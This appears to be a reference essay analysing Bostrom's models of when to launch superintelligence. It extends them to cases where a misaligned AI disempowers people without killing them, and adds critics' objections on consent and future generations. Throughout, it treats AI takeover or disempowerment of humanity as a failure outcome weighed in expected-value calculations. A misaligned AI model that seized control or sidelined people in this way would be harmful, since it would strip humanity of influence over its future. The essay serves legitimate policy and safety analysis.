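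Whether slower development makes takeover less likely depends on whether the extra time makes AI systems safer. If Amodei's 90-day waiting period became law, evaluators could test each model at the start and end and count the dangerous behaviours its developers had fixed. If the developers had fixed hardly any, the case for waiting would depend on what voters, courts and governments had done with the time.

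## What pace of AI development each evaluator should prefer

Someone who cares only about their own life should usually want to delay superintelligence by months or years rather than decades, and sometimes not at all. An impartial evaluator who counts future lives should accept a delay of decades if AI systems would waste the future, but has little reason to delay if they would use it nearly as well as people would. The possibility of comfortable disempowerment makes the two evaluators disagree more, because that outcome is much better than death for anyone who lives through it, but may be almost as bad as everyone dying by the impartial evaluator's standards.

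### A gamble on a much longer life

Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which takes a person-affecting view and counts only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so people alive today aren't safe without superintelligence either.

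He notes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He then supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the current rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone and otherwise succeeds, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. This exceeds 40 if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

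Nearly all of this comes from the longer life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, and doubling the quality of life would raise it to 67%. With 1,400 years to gain, the same doubling raises it only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 32.6 years now by Bostrom's formulas, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18.2. The break-even risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%, so a person who discounts at that rate should still accept a large risk of death, but not a near-certain one.

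### How long to wait

Besides launching today or never launching, people can launch after a delay. In Bostrom's fuller models, the risk that the launch kills everyone falls as researchers make AI systems safer. But he also assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so each person has a 2.5% chance (1 in 40) of dying in each year of waiting. The table gives Bostrom's results for the best delay for such a person if the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above it.

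| Assumption | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| The person is averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of a very long life. A better life after the launch shortens the delay because people go without that life while they wait. For risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that twice as much good life is only about 1.7 times as valuable, a figure he takes from studies of how people value longer lives. If the risk starts at 5% or less, nobody should wait under any of these assumptions.

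Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. Suppose the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and all years count equally. If the risk falls by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because they are dying faster than AI is becoming safer. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait 1.7 years, because by then researchers have removed nearly all the risk.

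Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause once the system exists is about nine months. If people could also shorten the first five years, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

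The advice to hurry depends on those rates, which are guesses. They are more plausible for tests of whether a finished system would kill people than for laws that protect people's influence, because such laws take far longer to write.

A fixed launch date is also worse than a rule that responds to evidence. Bostrom models a series of tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes. People do better if they launch early after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures. But tests like these can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

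No one can just choose a date, either. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, if anyone is clearly ahead. A worldwide ban could last much longer, but it might never end, and enforcing it could require a dangerous concentration of power.

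### If some failures leave people comfortable

Bostrom's calculations treat failure as death, but he notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The extension below is original to this reference. Let δ be the share of failures that leave people alive and comfortable but powerless, and assume the rest kill everyone. For someone who values those comfortable years as much as years of life today, a launch with failure risk x gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 + x × δ × L years, where L is the comfortable survivors' life expectancy.

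If they also live 1,400 years, launching can be better than never launching even when failure is certain (x = 1). The launch then gives δ × 1,400 years, which is more than the 40 years from never launching if δ exceeds 40/1,400, or about 3%.

That changes if the AI systems keep people comfortable but do nothing about ageing. Suppose half of failures leave survivors, who live another 40 years. The launch then gives 1,400 − 1,380x years, and the break-even risk is 1,360/1,380, or about 98.6%, compared with 97.1% without survivors. An ordinary lifespan in comfort therefore hardly affects the decision, which depends mostly on longevity, as it did in the original model.

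It therefore matters more whether powerless people would get those extra centuries than whether they would get the luxury apartment. Nesov's argument suggests that they would get them, because medicine would take a superintelligence almost no effort. But keeping people alive for 1,400 years requires AI systems to provide for them 35 times as long, and a system with only slight goodwill might let them age. One commenter on Bostrom's paper doubted that most people would get the treatment even after a success, since billionaires could keep it for themselves.

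The 3% threshold for δ is also very sensitive to discounting. The person who discounts at 3% a year should prefer a launch that is certain to fail over never launching only if δ exceeds 18.2/32.6, or about 56%. The middle estimates from earlier put δ, the chance of surviving a loss of influence in lasting comfort, at 36%. If those survivors lived 1,400 years, someone who counted all years equally could expect 0.36 × 1,400 = 504 years from such a launch, and should prefer it to the 40 years they have now. Someone who discounted at 3% should refuse it, because 36% is below 56%. The same estimate of δ can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on how much someone cares about the distant future, which most people have never had to decide.

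Comfortable survivors also shorten the delay that a self-interested person should want. Start with a 20% failure risk, and let k be the yearly rate at which it falls. For a short delay, we can work out the gains and losses per year of waiting:

- If every failure kills, a launch today gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Waiting costs 2.5% of that, or 28 years, but the person also lives through the year of waiting, so the net cost is 27. Lower risk adds k × 0.2 × 1,400 = 280k years. Delay first pays when k exceeds 27/280, or about 10%.
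- If half of failures leave survivors who live 1,400 comfortable years, the risk of death is only 10% and a launch today gives 1,260 years. Waiting costs 31.5 − 1 = 30.5 years and adds k × 0.1 × 1,400 = 140k. Delay first pays when k exceeds 30.5/140, or about 22%.

Safety research has to progress more than twice as fast to justify any wait, because half of the failures it prevents would have done this person no harm. With a 50% failure risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay drops from 9.4 years to 2.8. The woman who thinks a powerless life is only 80% as good would need k to exceed about 18% to justify waiting. If the surviving half lived only 40 years, the threshold would be almost the same as if they had died.

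These thresholds depend on how soon people expect to die. If every failure kills, someone with 10 years left should wait only if k exceeds about 40%, while someone with 80 years left should wait if it exceeds 5%. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people therefore have reason to want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Giving extra weight to the worst off would also favour speed.

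The 2.5% yearly death rate also overstates the loss of life from a short delay. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, or 0.8% of the eight billion now alive. People have 40 years left on average because most are young, and few young people die in any given year. At a death rate of 0.8%, delay becomes worthwhile once k reaches about 3% if every failure is fatal, or about 6% if half leave comfortable survivors. If the rate stayed that low, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but Bostrom's simplification still makes the case for hurrying look much stronger than it is.

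Some failures could also be worse than death. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if a few powerful people aligned AI to themselves, everyone else might end up in permanent servitude. If such lives were as long as the comfortable ones, as bad as those were good, and equally likely, the two would cancel out, and a self-interested person would again weigh failure as if it always meant death.

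### What waiting is worth to an impartial evaluator

Bostrom had examined the losses from delay more than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are burning out while nobody uses their energy. Even by the paper's most cautious estimate, more than ten trillion potential human lives are lost for every second that settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, is delayed. That might seem an overwhelming reason to hurry.

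But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay people could cause would last years or decades. A delay of 10 million years wastes about 1% of a billion years, so the paper concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points. If failure would destroy all of the future's value, an impartial evaluator who counts future lives should be willing to wait over 20 million years for that reduction.

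Whether the evaluator should accept a delay to reduce the risk of failure depends on a, the value AI systems would create with each unit of resources, relative to flourishing. A failure loses 1 − a of the value of flourishing, whether people survive with a small share of resources or go extinct and are succeeded by AI. If a is 0.9, cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth a tenth as much as if a were 0, but it still justifies a delay of two million years. If a is 1, the evaluator loses nothing when people lose control, and should not accept even a day's delay to prevent it.

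A more immediate danger of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, could destroy civilisation first. In a simple model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when another year of safety progress would only just make up for that danger. We can include a in this model. Let p be the risk of failure, k the yearly rate at which it falls, and λ the yearly risk of another catastrophe that leaves no civilisation. A launch is worth 1 − p(1 − a). Waiting another year adds kp(1 − a) and loses λ times the value of the launch. The gain and loss are equal when p(1 − a) = λ/(k + λ).

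The table uses an illustrative λ of 0.1% and the same risk as before, which starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Value AI produces (a) | Failure risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 30 years |
| 0 | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 22 years |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 7 years |
| 0.95 | 19% | 7 months |
| 1 | Any | None |

The delay changes little until a is close to 1. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be half as good as flourishing should still wait 22 years. If human-run futures would also fall short of flourishing, the delay depends on the ratio between the two values, so an evaluator who gives human-run futures 0.1 and AI-run futures 0.09 should wait seven years. If AI systems would do better than people, the evaluator has no reason to reduce this kind of failure. Uncertainty about a is a further reason to wait if research could reduce it, for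 example by showing whether AI systems are conscious.

At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year delay. An evaluator who counts all future lives equally would regret those deaths but think them worth accepting. On a person-affecting view, those deaths are most of what matters. An impartial evaluator who holds that view should want roughly the delay that is best for the average living person.

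A forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, illustrates the conflict with a 55-year-old who can have superintelligence today with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years, when they would already be dead, with a 1% risk. By Bostrom's figures, launching today offers them an expected 700 years, compared with perhaps 15 to 50 if they wait. Someone who counts all future generations would find the gamble abhorrent. A commenter replied that the real divide is between people who care about the very long term and people who don't. This is more accurate, because an unselfish person who counts only the living may also gamble. *Astronomical Waste* had already drawn the same distinction, concluding that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while someone with a person-affecting view should balance the risk of a catastrophe against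 the risk that people die of old age.

The economist Chad Jones considers wealth as another reason for speed. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a utilitarian planner decides how many years to run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, many years of growth may be worth the risk. If people soon have nearly everything that money can usefully buy, further growth adds little and extinction would end very good lives. The planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life remain valuable to people who gain little from extra consumption.

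### Consent and concern for descendants

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper leaves out consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would take the gamble, and thinks many would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He argues that it would be paternalistic to launch anyway because a calculation shows that they would benefit.

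Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised a related objection when the paper appeared on LessWrong. He argued that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the options, and that we can work out which choice serves which interests without settling who ought to choose. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result. A high break-even risk for the average person doesn't give a healthy 20-year-old a reason to let a dying billionaire decide.

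Kulveit also argued that life-years leave out much of what people want, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and pointed out that most of us already use devices we don't understand. But a person can understand a machine economy and still be unable to change it. Someone who minds that lack of control should value comfortable failure less and be willing to wait longer to avoid it.

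Bostrom argues that concern for younger relatives favours a later launch and concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. Häggström replies that this counts only relatives who are already alive. Someone who cares about great-grandchildren he will never meet has a reason to wait that concern for living grandparents cannot offset.

Other critics thought Bostrom had hidden how much his argument depends on leaving out future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that the paper calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Häggström suspected that Bostrom could recommend haste and then disown the recommendation. Bostrom pointed to the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and said he would not argue that the view is correct, only that it deserves a voice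 in a "moral parliament" of competing views. He added that governments act more as if they valued their present citizens than as if they valued all possible people equally.

Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, but people who count only their own years of life would lose nothing. Habryka is right that the existence of future people matters to most people and can change which pace of AI development they should prefer. Bostrom's results are best read as the preferences of one group in a society, or as part of what one person cares about, and he warns in the paper that they don't support any particular policy.

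In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic objected that this treats a 97% risk of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would call the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about the future should think the first is worse, because it probably leaves nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure is only about when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that allowing technology to progress may differ morally from killing a random group of people.

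Several commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for it if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, because most of them would still be alive at the end. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is. In the discussion, he said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly and that few people choose to have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival. He agreed that progress in either would be a good way to make waiting more attractive. A self-interested person who wants AI to slow down therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing.

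One commenter worried that people who planned to wait three years would reach the same conclusion every year and never launch. In Bostrom's model they would eventually launch, because the risk is lower each time they recalculate and each year of waiting shortens the remaining delay by a year. He does think a version of the problem could arise in practice, because if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may prefer to leave the risk of launching to the next.

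### Caring about yourself and the future

Most people care about both their own life and what happens after it. One commenter on Bostrom's paper reran his simplest timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the preferred delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

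Waiting slightly longer than is best for oneself does little personal harm, so early sacrifices reduce risk the most for their size. Waiting a year beyond the first eight months lowers life expectancy by less than two years and risk by almost two percentage points. The eleventh year lowers life expectancy by about 17 years and risk by only 0.7 points. A person who cares about both their own life and the future should stop waiting when they would lose more from another year than they think the future would gain.

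To find that point, imagine a woman with 40 years left who gives weight w to the future and 1 − w to her own life. She scores her own prospects as her expected years divided by 1,400, and the future as its value relative to flourishing. She thinks AI systems would create nothing of value, so a is 0 for her, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. The risk of failure again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The table shows the delay that maximises her combined score at Bostrom's 2.5% death rate. In the last column, the survivors live 1,400 years, and she values those years as highly as years with influence.

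| Weight on the future (w) | Every failure kills | Half of failures leave comfortable survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | No delay |
| 25% | 3 years | No delay |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 75% | 13 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 29 years | 29 years |

If every AI failure would kill the evaluator, her own interests already favour a short delay, and even a small concern for the future makes her wait longer. If she expects to survive failure in comfort, her own interests no longer favour waiting, and she should wait only if she gives the future a weight of more than about 36%. Someone who cares about later generations, but twice as much about herself, could therefore reasonably support an immediate launch that she would strongly oppose if she expected failure to kill her.

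Her self-interest and her concern for the future may also favor different uses of the time. Suppose researchers find a way to make half of all failures comfortable without making failure any less likely. For her personally, that is as good as cutting the risk of failure from 20% to 10%, but it does almost nothing for the future, because AI systems would waste the galaxies either way. She would have to decide whether researchers should work on making AI systems kind to people or on keeping people in charge.

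Her weights matter less if she is more hopeful about AI systems. When every failure kills, she should wait about one year instead of 6.6 if she thinks a is 0.9 and gives equal weight to herself and the future. If she learned that her yearly risk of death was well below 2.5%, she should wait longer, even if she cared no more about the future.
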